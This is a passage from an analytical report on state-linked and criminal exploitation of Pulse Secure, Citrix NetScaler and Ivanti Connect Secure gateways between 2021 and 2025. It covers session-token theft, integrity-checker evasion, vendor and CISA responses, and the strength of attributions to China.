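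The US government had made no formal attribution by June 2021, according to CBS News. China denied involvement, and its embassy spokesman in Washington called the accusation "irresponsible and ill-intentioned", ClearanceJobs (2021) reported. The link to China has good support from private investigators who examined the devices, but it lacks the public government backing that the attribution of the vaccine attacks to APT29 had.

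### What the victims said

The best-known victims reported little or no harm:

| Organisation | What it said had happened | What it said about data |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | A compromise in one laboratory, quickly isolated from its core networks | No data or customer information accessed or stolen |
| Metropolitan Water District of Southern California | One compromised gateway, which it took out of service | No known theft |
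| Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), New York | Three of its 18 computer systems affected | No data loss |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | No evidence of a compromise; it told CISA that the agency's report was false | No statement reported |

The MTA's account is the most detailed. The MTA hired Mandiant, whose audit found no breach of employee or customer information and no effect on operational systems, according to WABC's *Hackers breached several of MTA's computer systems in April* (2021). The MTA still made some 3,700 employees and contractors change their passwords, UPI (2021) reported. A week after learning of the attack, officials had still worried that the intruders might have entered operational systems or kept a back door, according to a New York Times report quoted by Joe.My.God. (2021).

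These statements are a poor guide to the campaign as a whole. Mandiant found evidence of data theft at many organisations, which it did not name. It had direct evidence that UNC2630, UNC2717 and other Chinese groups had stolen passwords, emails and intellectual property with both commercial and military uses. It had not directly seen theft for purely commercial advantage, which China and the United States had agreed in 2015 not to sponsor. Defence contractors that had lost military designs had more reason to stay silent than organisations with nothing to report. Where intruders had edited logs and deleted archives, data could have been stolen even if investigators found no evidence of it.

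Pulse Secure was itself a victim, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in February 2026 and summarised in *VPN flaws allowed Chinese hackers to compromise dozens of Ivanti customers* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). Ivanti discovered in February 2021 that Chinese hackers had breached Pulse Secure's network through a backdoor they had planted in the company's VPN software. The hackers used the same backdoor to reach 119 other organisations. Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices* adds that the hackers got into a data centre in California, though Ivanti said they did not reach its internal network.

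Bloomberg's account leaves open whether the hackers planted the backdoor on individual gateways or in the software that Pulse Secure shipped to customers. A backdoor in the shipped software would be far more serious, because customers could not have avoided it by updating. Mandiant said in April 2021 that it had no indication of tampering with Pulse Secure's network or software distribution, which makes individual gateways more likely. Even so, if Bloomberg's dates are right, Ivanti knew about the breach of its subsidiary at least seven weeks before the public warning of 20 April.

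## Citrix Bleed, 2023, and its successors in 2025: taking over sessions after login

Intruders on Pulse Secure gateways bypassed MFA by rewriting the login code. In 2023, attackers got into networks behind NetScaler gateways without changing the login code or taking control of the device. They used a flaw, CVE-2023-4966, which researchers nicknamed Citrix Bleed, to copy the session tokens of staff who had already logged in.

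Google has since linked some of the attacks before the fix to a suspected Chinese espionage group, but criminals using LockBit ransomware carried out the best-documented break-ins. In 2025, attackers exploited three more NetScaler flaws before Citrix disclosed them.

### How a stolen token defeats MFA

Programs keep data in buffers, which are fixed-size blocks of memory. The security firm Rapid7 (2023) explained that Citrix Bleed let an outsider read large amounts of memory past the end of a buffer. Without logging in, the outsider sent the appliance a specially crafted request, and the reply contained data stored beyond the buffer. That data sometimes included valid session tokens. Unlike CVE-2023-3519, another NetScaler flaw from that year, Citrix Bleed did not let attackers run commands on the appliance.

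The gateway accepts a session token in place of a fresh login, so an attacker who has copied a token doesn't have to pass MFA of any type. Hardware keys protect logins better than phone codes, but neither protects a session that is already open.

The intruder starts with whatever permissions the real user had. Hackread's *Mandiant Tracks Four Uncategorized Groups Exploiting Citrix Vulnerability* quotes Timothy Morris of the security company Tanium as saying that a hijacked session could be low-risk or extremely high-risk depending on whose it was. In the cases Mandiant investigated, intruders then collected more passwords inside the network and used remote desktop connections to reach other machines.

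The flaw affected NetScaler devices that customers had set up as remote-access gateways or as login servers for other applications. According to *CVE-2023-4966*, NetScaler's statement to customers (Shetty, 2023), devices that only balanced traffic were not affected. Citrix rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Citrix had offered a workaround for an earlier flaw in December 2019, but this time customers could only install the update.

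### Why the update was not enough

The update stopped the leak but did not end open sessions, as Mandiant's Charles Carmakal warned in Dark Reading's *Critical Citrix Bug Exploited as a Zero-Day, 'Patching Is Not Enough'*. Anvilogic reported that Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, said sessions survived even a restart of the device.

Administrators therefore had to end every session themselves. They had to update first, because an unpatched device can leak the new tokens too.

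Citrix released the update on 10 October 2023. Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023), first issued on 17 October, advised ending all sessions. NetScaler gave the same advice on 23 October. A customer who updated on the first day and read only the vendor's notices may have believed for almost two weeks that no further action was needed. CISA's entry for the flaw, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2023), lists ending all sessions as part of the required action.

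Customers also had no good way to find out whether anyone had stolen a token. Mandiant found no logs or other artefacts on the appliances that recorded exploitation. According to Hackread, the device's web server did not log requests to the vulnerable address. Unlike the Pulse Secure intruders, who had deleted evidence, these attackers therefore had no record of exploitation to remove.

Using a stolen token could still leave traces. Mandiant told investigators to look for logins to internal systems from unusual places, and for logins with no record of a successful MFA check. A separate firewall in front of the gateway might have recorded the original requests. An organisation without such records could not rule out a theft, so Mandiant suggested changing every gateway user's password as a precaution. Shetty told customers that the vendor could not provide forensic analysis to determine whether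 a device had been compromised.

### From six quiet weeks to mass exploitation

Citrix staff found the flaw, and Shetty wrote that the company knew of no attacks when it released the update. Mandiant was already investigating session takeovers that it could not yet explain. After Citrix disclosed the flaw, Mandiant connected the takeovers to it, and reported on 17 October that attackers had been exploiting it since late August, about six weeks before the update.

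The security firm Assetnote published a technical analysis and working exploit code on 25 October, according to Help Net Security's *Citrix NetScaler bug exploited in the wild since August (CVE-2023-4966)* (2023). SecurityWeek's *Mass Exploitation of ‘Citrix Bleed’ Vulnerability Underway* reported that mass exploitation began around the same time. Beaumont doubted that the published code had triggered it, because several groups already seemed to have the technical details.

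The breach at Xfinity, an American cable and internet provider, supports him. Intruders were in its systems between 16 and 19 October, a week before Assetnote's publication, and exposed the data of about 36 million people, according to The Record's *36 million people affected by data breach at Xfinity*. Xfinity said in its *Notice To Customers of Data Security Incident* (2023) that it had "promptly patched and mitigated" its systems and later discovered that someone had got in first. The intruders arrived six days after the update came out. Many large companies would consider updating within a week or two reasonably fast, but that was too slow for this flaw.

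Beaumont warned that roughly half of NetScaler customers had still not updated by the end of October. Some may not have known they needed to, because Citrix alerted only customers who had signed up for its security bulletins, and the first bulletin gave no indication that attacks were under way. Paul Brucciani of the security firm WithSecure gave another explanation in Computer Weekly's *US government reinforces ICBC hack link to Citrix Bleed*, saying that large companies face thousands of other flaws and cannot easily take complex systems offline to update them.

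Beaumont also said that attackers had taken session tokens from more than 20,000 servers. This is one researcher's figure, and it counts servers that lost tokens, not intrusions into the networks behind them. Attackers with thousands of tokens have to choose which to use before the sessions end. Computer Weekly noted in November that known criminal use of Citrix Bleed had not reached the scale of that year's attacks through the file-transfer program MOVEit, which hit more than a thousand organisations.

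Mandiant saw victims in government, technology, and legal and professional services across the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. It suspected that there were far more victims, in more sectors.

### LockBit's victims

LockBit is a ransomware operation whose affiliates carry out the attacks. Boeing saw them use Citrix Bleed to enter Boeing Distribution, its parts business, which runs on a separate network environment. Computer Weekly reported that data stolen in the attack had since appeared in public. On 21 November 2023, CISA, the FBI, Australia's cyber security agency and a centre that shares threat information among American states published *#StopRansomware* (2023), which drew partly on Boeing's evidence.

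LockBit affiliates also used commercial remote-administration tools such as AnyDesk and Splashtop. Once such a tool is running on an internal machine, ending the gateway sessions no longer shuts the intruder out. The advisory also lists Windows password-extraction tools among the signs of compromise. An organisation that was late to update and clear its sessions therefore had to search its whole network.

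The link between Citrix Bleed and the attack on Boeing is well sourced, because Boeing supplied the evidence and two governments published it. The link is probable but less certain for the attack on the American brokerage unit of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). Banking Dive dates the discovery of that attack to 8 November 2023. According to a Reuters account in Computer Weekly, staff had to switch to webmail and the unit temporarily owed the bank BNY Mellon $9 billion.

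Beaumont found scanning data showing that ICBC had been running a NetScaler device without the update. The US Treasury then pointed to Citrix Bleed in a note to the financial industry, but said it had not yet fully established how the attackers got in. SC Media's *Major LockBit ransomware attacks facilitated by Citrix Bleed exploitation* reported that officials had "confirmed" the link, which goes further than the note. Both articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal report.

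Beaumont also connected the flaw to LockBit attacks on the port operator DP World Australia and the law firm Allen & Overy. He said many of the gang's victims had very large security budgets (quoted in Dissent, 2023, *LockBit ransomware group assemble strike team to breach banks, law firms*). A large budget did not help much if the organization installed the update late.

### How far this was state exploitation

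At the end of October 2023, Mandiant was tracking four uncategorized (UNC) groups that exploited the flaw, but it did not attribute them to any country. The groups used some of the same reconnaissance commands and Windows utilities, but Mandiant had low confidence in these overlaps because many intruders use such tools. The list of victims also doesn't show whether the groups worked for a state, because spies and ransomware gangs both have reasons to break into governments and law firms.

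The link to a state came a year and a half later, in April 2025, when Google, which owns Mandiant, published a report on attacks against Ivanti gateways by UNC5221, a suspected China-nexus espionage group. The report (copy held by GCVE) also says that Google had seen UNC5221 exploit CVE-2023-4966 as a zero-day. Help Net Security's *Ivanti VPN customers targeted via unrecognized RCE vulnerability (CVE-2025-22457)* (2025) and SecurityWeek repeated Google's statement without independently confirming it.

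Google's statement deserves some weight because its own investigators had handled the 2023 intrusions. But it is one sentence in a report about a different product, and it doesn't establish whether UNC5221 was one of Mandiant's four groups. The terms "suspected" and "China-nexus" also make it much weaker than the governments' attribution of the vaccine attacks to APT29.

Most likely, an espionage group was among those exploiting the flaw before Citrix disclosed it on 10 October, and criminals joined in afterwards. Google did not say that UNC5221 was the only early user, so criminals may also have had the flaw before that date. "State exploitation" fairly describes some of the zero-day attacks, but it does not describe the attacks whose victims are publicly known. LockBit carried out those attacks, except the one on Xfinity, which did not identify the intruder.

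### Three more zero-days in 2025

Citrix disclosed three seriously exploited NetScaler flaws in the ten weeks from 17 June to 26 August 2025:

| Flaw | Disclosed in 2025 | Earliest reported exploitation | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5777 ("CitrixBleed 2") | 17 June | Before disclosure, exact date unpublished | Contents of memory, including session tokens |
| CVE-2025-6543 | 25 June | Early May | Probably the ability to run commands |
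| CVE-2025-7775 | 26 August | Before disclosure, exact date unpublished | Possibly the ability to run commands |

CVE-2025-5777, which Beaumont named CitrixBleed 2, most closely resembled the 2023 flaw because it also leaked live session tokens. On 24 June the Dutch cyber security centre (NCSC-NL) corrected its advisory, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in Citrix NetScaler ADC en NetScaler Gateway* (2025), to say that attackers could exploit the flaw remotely, contrary to what it had previously understood. Customers who had read the first version had less reason to hurry, although NCSC-NL had raised its rating to the highest level on 18 June.

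#### When the exploitation of CitrixBleed 2 began

In late June Citrix said it had no evidence of anyone exploiting CVE-2025-5777, according to Help Net Security's *CitrixBleed 2 might be actively exploited (CVE-2025-5777)*. But Splunk reports that the security firm ReliaQuest had seen attacks that it attributed to the flaw with medium confidence. By 7 July, Tenable's *CVE-2025-5777, CVE-2025-6543* was citing reports of exploitation from mid-June.

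GreyNoise, which runs decoy systems across the internet to record attacks, first dated the start of the attacks to 1 July. Stone, writing for the company, reported that it then wrote a detection rule for the flaw and applied it to traffic it had already stored. This moved the date back to 23 June, eleven days before exploit code became public on 4 July.

In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reported still earlier attempts to exploit CitrixBleed 2. Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, had recorded them before Citrix disclosed the flaw, which means it was a zero-day. Amazon gave no exact date for the attempts.

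These accounts are mostly consistent with one another. Each observer could report only what had reached its own sensors or customers, so each date is the latest that exploitation could have begun. Citrix's position was the weakest basis for reassurance because the default logs on its devices could not reveal the attacks, as Beaumont noted in Help Net Security's *Check for CitrixBleed 2 exploitation even if you patched quickly! (CVE-2025-5777)* (2025). Evidence from customers' devices would therefore probably have taken a long time to reach Citrix.

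CISA confirmed the exploitation on 10 July and gave federal agencies one day to respond, according to The Record. On 18 July NCSC-NL (2025) advised all NetScaler users to investigate whether someone had exploited the flaw on their devices.

#### Who was behind it

GreyNoise traced the early attempts to internet addresses in China, which shows where the machines were but not who controlled them. The attempts went to GreyNoise's decoy NetScaler devices and not to its other sensors, which suggests that someone had picked the targets deliberately.

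Amazon found that whoever exploited CitrixBleed 2 before its disclosure also had a zero-day in Cisco's Identity Services Engine, a product that controls which users and devices may join a company's network. CJ Moses, the Amazon security chief who wrote the report, told CyberScoop he had high confidence that one attacker was behind both. The backdoor the attacker had built for the Cisco product ran only in memory. Amazon concluded that the attacker was "highly resourced" and had either advanced research skills or access to information about undisclosed flaws.

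Amazon did not name a state, though that description would fit one, and Decipher's *APT Targets Cisco and Citrix Zero Days* (2025) calls the attacker unidentified. Amazon also saw the attacker using both flaws indiscriminately across the internet. An espionage group normally has reason to save such valuable flaws for chosen targets, because wide use makes discovery more likely. The evidence for a state is therefore weaker than for the 2023 flaw, where Google at least named a group.

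#### The session problem again

NCSC-NL (2025) warned that open sessions again survived the update. This time Citrix told customers to clear sessions, but Beaumont said its instructions left out the session type that mattered. An attacker whose remote desktop connection had been cut could reconnect, because the login token behind it was still valid.

The mistake was new, and it may have affected the more careful customers, who had learned from 2023 and followed all of the vendor's instructions. NCSC-NL later listed five commands for clearing different kinds of sessions and connections, including login sessions.

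### CVE-2025-6543 and the Dutch investigation

Citrix disclosed CVE-2025-6543 on 25 June 2025, eight days after CitrixBleed 2, and said attackers were already exploiting it. The company described the effects as denial of service and unintended control flow. Control flow is the order in which a program runs its instructions, and attackers who can change it may be able to make the program run their own code. Rapid7 therefore read the description as a strong sign that the flaw allowed remote code execution without a login.

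NCSC-NL began investigating on 16 July. Techzine reported that it found attackers had been using the flaw since early May, about seven weeks before Citrix published anything. They had broken into several critical organisations in the Netherlands and erased their traces. Security Affairs' *Dutch NCSC* also reports that the country's Public Prosecution Service was hit.

The erased traces support Rapid7's reading, since an attacker who could only crash a device could not have erased them. They also distinguish these attacks from Citrix Bleed and CitrixBleed 2, where the intruder took over an employee's session and ending all sessions at least removed that access. After CVE-2025-6543, customers had to consider that an attacker might control the appliance itself, as Pulse Secure's customers had to in 2021.

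NCSC-NL attributed the attacks to "one or more actors using sophisticated methods" and named no country. It said that some questions about the attacks might never be answered. Unlike the Dutch intelligence services in January 2020, NCSC-NL had to work from devices on which the intruders had erased their traces. The intruders' patience and care in removing evidence are not enough to show which government, if any, they worked for.

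### CVE-2025-7775

On 26 August 2025 Citrix fixed three flaws, including another memory flaw, CVE-2025-7775. Tesorion's *Critical vulnerabilities in Citrix NetScaler ADC and Gateway* reports Citrix's statement that attackers were already exploiting CVE-2025-7775 on devices without the update. According to NCSC-NL (2025), this flaw could crash the device and possibly let an attacker run code on it. Customers needed to update only the appliances they ran themselves, because Citrix had already updated its cloud services.

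The flaw was technically similar to CVE-2025-6543, but NCSC-NL's warning was more direct. The agency mentioned possible code execution from the start and expected large-scale abuse soon because the vulnerable configuration was so common. It did not identify the attackers in its advisory.

Customers were also somewhat better equipped to check their devices than in 2023. NCSC-NL had published a script for detecting break-ins through CVE-2025-6543, and now told customers that the script would work for later flaws too.

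## Ivanti Connect Secure, 2024 and 2025: chained flaws, failed checks and an order to disconnect

UNC5221, the suspected Chinese group that Google linked to Citrix Bleed, is better known for breaking into Ivanti Connect Secure, the renamed Pulse Secure gateway. It began exploiting two zero-days in the gateway in December 2023. Ivanti disclosed them in January 2024 but had no patch for three weeks, and attackers soon bypassed the workaround. CISA then ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect their Ivanti devices, days after an intruder broke into two of CISA's own systems.

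The group began exploiting another zero-day in December 2024. By March 2025 it was exploiting a flaw that Ivanti had already fixed and classed as a minor bug.

### How the two flaws worked together

CVE-2023-46805 was an authentication bypass that let an outsider reach restricted parts of the gateway's web software without logging in. CVE-2024-21887 was a command-injection flaw. The software passed text from a web request to the operating system without checking it properly, so an attacker could hide commands in that text and the device would run them.

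On its own, the bypass did not run commands, and the injection flaw was of little use to someone who could not get past the login. Together they let anyone on the internet run code remotely on every supported version of the product. Their severity scores of 8.2 and 9.1 out of 10 did not reflect this combined danger, because such scores rate each flaw separately.

Volexity discovered the attacks in early December 2023 after seeing suspicious lateral movement on a customer network it was monitoring, according to CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*. As in the October 2026 case, the first sign came from the network behind the gateway, not the gateway itself. Lin, Wallace and colleagues (2024), writing for Mandiant, dated the earliest exploitation to 3 December.

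The attackers stole configuration data and planted web shells. They also altered the gateway's login page so it sent staff passwords to a website they controlled. In some cases CISA investigated, intruders then took over the victim's whole Windows domain, using passwords stored on the gateway and network tools that Ivanti had installed on it.

### From fewer than ten victims to thousands of devices

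When Ivanti disclosed the flaws on 10 January 2024, it knew of fewer than ten affected customers. Five days later, Volexity had found more than 1,700 compromised devices, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Ivanti Zero-Days Exploited By Multiple Actors Globally* reported. By 18 January the count had passed 2,100, all with the GIFTEDVISITOR web shell, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Volexity thought its numbers were too low because its scan did not work on devices that already had Ivanti's workaround or that their owners had taken offline, and attackers could have compromised those devices beforehand. Ivanti told customers in February that third-party figures were "incorrect or inflated", but it gave no total of its own, whereas Volexity had explained how it counted. Volexity's figure covers infected devices rather than networks that attackers explored. Mandiant found that much of the activity was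 automated and that attackers followed up on a smaller number of devices.

Disclosure probably caused much of the increase. Once customers start closing a flaw, an espionage group no longer gains by using it sparingly. It may break into as many devices as it can and choose among them later. Other attackers joined in. Mandiant attributed the mass attempts to a small number of China-nexus groups.

The victims included government and military departments, national telecommunications companies, defence contractors, banks and technology companies, according to SC Media's *Attacks on Ivanti 0days scale to 1,700 VPNs*. One named victim was MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government.

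### A workaround that failed and patches that came late

Ivanti planned to release patches for different versions in stages, from the week of 22 January to the week of 19 February, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Until their patch arrived, customers could import a settings file that blocked the known attack. This workaround lasted nine days, whereas the one Citrix had asked its customers to rely on in December 2019 had held.

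Lin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reported in *Cutting Edge, Part 3* that UNC5325, a suspected Chinese group, was exploiting another flaw, CVE-2024-21893, by 19 January. This server-side request forgery flaw let an attacker make the gateway send a request to one of its own internal services, which accepted the request because it came from inside. The workaround had blocked the original route to the command-injection flaw without fixing the flaw itself, so attackers could still reach it with a forged request.

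The new flaw was in the component that handles federated login, which protects staff passwords but adds code that can contain mistakes.

Ivanti disclosed CVE-2024-21893 on 31 January, along with a new workaround and its first patches, which covered only some versions. Less than twelve hours later, Mandiant found a new variant of a web shell called BUSHWALK on a compromised device. On 8 February, Ivanti disclosed another flaw in the federated login component, CVE-2024-22024. It affected versions that customers had just installed to fix the earlier flaws, so they had to update again.

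Ivanti had a fix for every supported version by 14 February, five weeks after the first disclosure. The first patches came about a week behind its original schedule, but the last came slightly ahead of it.

### The order to disconnect

On 19 January CISA (2024) issued Emergency Directive 24-01, which told civilian federal agencies to apply the workaround, report signs of a break-in, and install each update within 48 hours of its release. Agencies had to remove only devices they knew were compromised.

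Twelve days later, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* required agencies to disconnect every Connect Secure device, and every copy of the related product Policy Secure, by 11:59 p.m. on Friday 2 February. In the Pulse Secure emergency of 2021, agencies could keep using devices that passed the integrity checker. This time they had to disconnect even those devices, because CISA had seen intruders evade the workaround and remove enough of their traces to make the checker less reliable.

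To reconnect a device, an agency had to save its configuration, factory-reset it, rebuild it with a supported version of the software and reload the configuration. It then had to replace the certificates, keys and passwords that the device had held or exposed.

CISA also told agencies to assume that attackers had compromised the domain accounts associated with the gateway. By 1 March, agencies had to reset the passwords of accounts on their own networks twice and cancel Kerberos tickets, which prove to other Windows machines that a user has already logged in. They also had to cancel the equivalent tokens for cloud accounts. Agencies had to take these steps even if they had found no sign of an intruder.

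Ivanti complained that journalists had reported only the first step. It also said, correctly, that CISA had never told agencies to remove its products permanently, since the order described how to bring them back. But Ivanti called taking a system offline for repair "standard operating procedure", and CISA's language was more severe. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2*, issued on 9 February, warned that continuing to run the devices carried a significant risk that attackers would get in and stay. On 29 February CISA and its partners, including the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, urged all organisations to consider that risk when deciding whether to keep using them.

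### The breach of CISA's own systems

An intruder was active on an Ivanti gateway at CISA from 23 to 26 January, within days of the agency's first directive. The gateway protected the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT), where chemical plants filed security information. A second system, now called CISA Gateway, was also compromised. The Record described it as holding critical information about how parts of US infrastructure depend on each other.

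CISA's director, Jen Easterly, later wrote that the agency had quickly complied with its own directive. According to SC Media's *Over 100K possibly impacted by Ivanti related CISA compromise*, CISA executive Brandon Wales said the intruder had evaded Ivanti's workaround and its integrity checker. This fits the CVE-2024-21893 bypass, which attackers were already using. However, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, referred only to zero-days. CISA learned of the problem from a security researcher and one of its suppliers.

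In a letter to chemical companies that June, CISA (2024) said the intruder had installed an advanced web shell and used it several times over two days. Investigators found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond the gateway or taken data. CSAT held plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans, as well as personal details of 506,191 people whom the government had screened for links to terrorism. CISA had encrypted all this data, and told the companies that the keys "were hidden from the type of access" the intruder had.

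In April, DHS had sent Congress a less reassuring notice, which Grassley (2025), a US senator, later attached to a letter asking for more information. The notice disclosed that copies of the encryption keys were stored within the CSAT environment, though CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them. Because the old system gave investigators limited visibility, CISA could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". The lack of evidence of access or exfiltration is therefore less reassuring than the June letter suggested. Encryption provided a second barrier, but it would have been stronger if CISA had kept the keys outside that environment.

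As of 21 April 2024, CISA had not identified the intruder. DHS said the tactics were consistent with those in CISA's advisories on state-sponsored attackers, without attributing the intrusion to a state.

### Why the integrity checker missed intruders

Ivanti's checker compares file fingerprints with a stored list called a manifest. One version runs on the gateway at regular intervals, and customers can run a separate external version. In several investigations, CISA found web shells on devices that had passed both.

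Some intruders removed their traces by overwriting the files they had changed and resetting the files' dates, so the next scan found nothing abnormal. Ivanti acknowledged that its tool takes a snapshot of the device's current state and cannot necessarily detect earlier activity if an attacker has returned the device to a clean state.

The new BUSHWALK variant exploited both the scan's timing and the folders it skipped. The checker ignores some folders because their files change constantly and would cause false alarms. Lin and colleagues at Mandiant found that UNC5325 kept an encrypted copy of the web shell in one of these folders. To use it, the attackers replaced a genuine file with it and added that file to the checker's list of exceptions. Afterwards they put everything back. The internal checker ran every two hours by default, so it could miss activity that began and ended between scans.

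According to CISA, the more basic weakness was that owners could not independently verify a device if software on it could alter the tool used to check it. CISA advised buyers to look for products they could restore from trusted media, meaning a copy of the software that an attacker on the device could not have altered. Without that option, CISA said, the only remedy was to return the device to the manufacturer.

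Ivanti replied that it had never meant customers to rely on the checker alone. On 27 February it released an improved external version that showed customers any new or altered files directly. Previously, Ivanti's support staff had to decrypt those files for them. CISA recommended using the new version and searching the surrounding network.

### Whether a factory reset was enough

CISA and Ivanti disagreed more sharply about what happens after a reset. CISA's researchers installed a free virtual version of the gateway on a closed network with its own Active Directory. They used the January flaws to extract the domain administrator's password, which the gateway had saved during set-up. They also recovered the passwords of users who were logged in and of others whose sessions had ended.

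The researchers reported that an attacker with this level of control could stay on the device through upgrades and factory resets while the checker showed a clean installation. Elsewhere in the same advisory, CISA wrote more cautiously that an attacker "may be able to" do so. It advised organisations to assume that a sophisticated attacker could remain dormant on a reset device for an unknown time.

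Mandiant had seen attackers known as UNC5325 try something similar. Their malware, LITTLELAMB.WOOLTEA, tried to insert itself into the stored copy of the software that a gateway uses for a factory reset. The attempts failed because that copy had a different encryption key from the running version, as it does on any device that has been updated at least once. Mandiant and Ivanti examined one affected device after a reset and found no trace of the malware.

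Ivanti said that it, CISA and Mandiant had not seen CISA's laboratory technique used in real attacks. It argued that an attacker who tried the technique remotely would lose the connection to the device and so would not gain persistence. It added that customers who had patched and successfully reset their devices were not at risk. When CRN asked about the difference between the two accounts, Ivanti did not directly address it.

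Ivanti also conceded that resets of virtual devices "have not been consistently successful", and now told customers with virtual gateways to install a fresh copy instead. This weakens its case, because CISA had tested a virtual device. The lack of real cases is also hard to interpret, because CISA found that an administrator could not confirm that a device was clean without decrypting a protected part of its disk, which was not easy.

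The only known attempts by real attackers failed, so a physical device that its owner had patched and successfully reset was probably clean in early 2024. That may be enough for most organisations, but one that expects a state to attack it would be safer with a new device or a fresh installation, because the expense of replacing a gateway is small compared with the damage an intruder could do.

### The false upgrade

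On 8 January 2025 Ivanti disclosed CVE-2025-0282, a buffer overflow that let attackers run code on a gateway remotely without logging in. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues (2025), in *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation*, reported that attackers had been using the flaw since mid-December 2024. The exploit worked only on specific versions, so the attackers first sent requests to find out which version a gateway was running.

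This time the integrity checker's warnings, along with other security tools, helped Ivanti and its customers discover the break-ins. But the attackers had prepared for the checker and for how customers respond to a warning.

Malware called PHASEJAM blocked real upgrades. When an administrator tried to install one, the device displayed a convincing thirteen-step progress report but installed nothing. The malware then copied the new version number into place, so the gateway appeared up to date while it ran the old, vulnerable software with the attackers' tools still on it. It also calculated new fingerprints for the files it had altered and wrote them into the manifest, so the internal checker compared those files with the attackers' values.

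A second program, SPAWNANT, let the upgrade go ahead and copied itself into the new version, much as attackers had done on Pulse Secure gateways in 2021. Ivanti digitally signs the manifest to reveal tampering. SPAWNANT created its own pair of signing keys, signed the altered manifest and replaced the key used to verify it, so the signature gave little protection.

The attackers also stopped the gateway from sending log entries to other machines, then deleted entries on the device itself. Organisations that store logs elsewhere would still have had the earlier records. A gateway that suddenly stops sending logs is suspicious, but someone has to be monitoring the logs to notice.

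On some devices, malware called DRYHOOK captured usernames and passwords from successful logins. The attackers also copied a database that could contain session data, certificates and keys for other services. They used the gateway's directory service account to reach other machines, including Active Directory servers. A year earlier CISA had advised giving that account as few permissions as possible, which would have reduced the losses.

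In March 2025, CISA described RESURGE, another program associated with this flaw (CISA, 2025). It could survive a restart, manipulate integrity checks, copy a web shell to the gateway's boot disk and alter the software image used to start the device. CISA did not say it survived a factory reset. But by then attackers were altering the startup software in real intrusions, which makes CISA's warning from the previous year look less theoretical.

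### An exploit worked out from a patch

Ivanti fixed CVE-2025-22457 on 11 February 2025 without realising how serious it was. The flaw was another buffer overflow, but an attacker could use only a limited set of characters to trigger it. Ivanti therefore believed the bug was low-risk and could at most cause a denial of service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese State Hackers Exploiting Newly Disclosed Ivanti Flaw*. Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025) quoted Ivanti as saying it had first classified the flaw as "a product bug".

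Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the code that changed and work out what was wrong with it. Mandiant believes that UNC5221 did this and then found, through what it called "a complicated process", a way to run commands despite the limited characters. In *UNC5221 Exploits Ivanti Connect Secure Zero-Day to Deploy TRAILBLAZE and BRUSHFIRE*, Larsen wrote that the group "likely" found the flaw by analysing the patch, and dated the first attacks to mid-March. This is an inference, and the group could have found the flaw independently, but the month between the patch and the first known attacks fits Mandiant's explanation.

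Ivanti disclosed the flaw as a critical vulnerability on 3 April, more than seven weeks after fixing it. Larsen calls it a zero-day in his title but an n-day in his text. N-day is more accurate because a fix already existed. But customers had no reason to treat the February release as urgent. Citrix's customers faced a similar problem with CVE-2026-8452 in the summer of 2026.

In this case, an organisation would have been protected if it installed every gateway update within a month, whatever the vendor said about it, but might not have been if it first sorted updates by their stated severity. Vendors can misjudge severity in good faith, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for those mistakes.

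The month's grace did not help organizations still running version 9, which had reached end of life. Wolfram, Edie and colleagues reported for Mandiant in April 2025 that attackers were exploiting that version too. Ivanti had said in 2024 that version 9's hardware was not powerful enough for the newer operating system, so owners had to buy new equipment or move to a cloud service.

### How firm the link to China is

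Private companies provided the main attributions, under several names:

| Label | Activity on Connect Secure | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| UTA0178 (Volexity) | The first two zero-days, from December 2023 | "Reason to believe" it is a Chinese "nation-state level" attacker |
| UNC5221 (Mandiant) | The same two zero-days, CVE-2025-0282 and CVE-2025-22457 | Suspected China-nexus espionage group |
| UNC5325 (Mandiant) | CVE-2024-21893, from January 2024 | Suspected Chinese espionage group; linked with moderate confidence to UNC3886 |
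| UNC5337 (Mandiant) | The SPAWN family of malware | Merged into UNC5221 after January 2025 |

UTA0178 and UNC5221 are probably two names for the same attackers, since both are used for attackers who exploited the same two zero-day flaws in the same month. Volexity was guarded about the evidence but pointed to a state-level attacker, as iTnews reported in *Ivanti patches two exploited zero-day bugs*. Mandiant linked UNC5325 to UNC3886 through shared techniques and similar malware. UNC3886 is another suspected Chinese espionage group, known for attacking network devices and the software that runs virtual servers.

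UNC5221 returned to the same product repeatedly, which supports the view that it is a well-funded espionage group. It had detailed knowledge of Ivanti's upgrade system and wrote tools that would be useless on other devices. That shows investment and patience, but not who paid for the work. CISA and its foreign partners did not attribute the attacks to a country in their February 2024 advisory, though they cited Chinese state hackers as an example of intruders who stay quiet for long periods. A 2025 Infosecurity Magazine headline about "Chinese State Hackers" left out Mandiant's qualification.

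The attribution is about as strong as the one for the 2021 Pulse Secure attacks, and much weaker than the governments' finding on APT29. It also covers only some of the break-ins. Once the January 2024 flaws were public, any of several groups could have infected a given gateway.

### What Ivanti changed

Besides improving the checker, Ivanti pressed customers to leave version 9. It had announced that version's end of life in July 2022 but was still supporting it in February 2024 at customers' request. Version 22 uses a newer Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), runs on a new hardware platform and drops the older open-source components. Ivanti denied that those components had made version 9 vulnerable, saying it had added the relevant security fixes without changing the components' version numbers.

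Ivanti also reviewed its code with outside experts. The review found CVE-2024-22024, which watchTowr reported independently before Ivanti published it. Ivanti first left watchTowr out of its announcement and later credited the firm.

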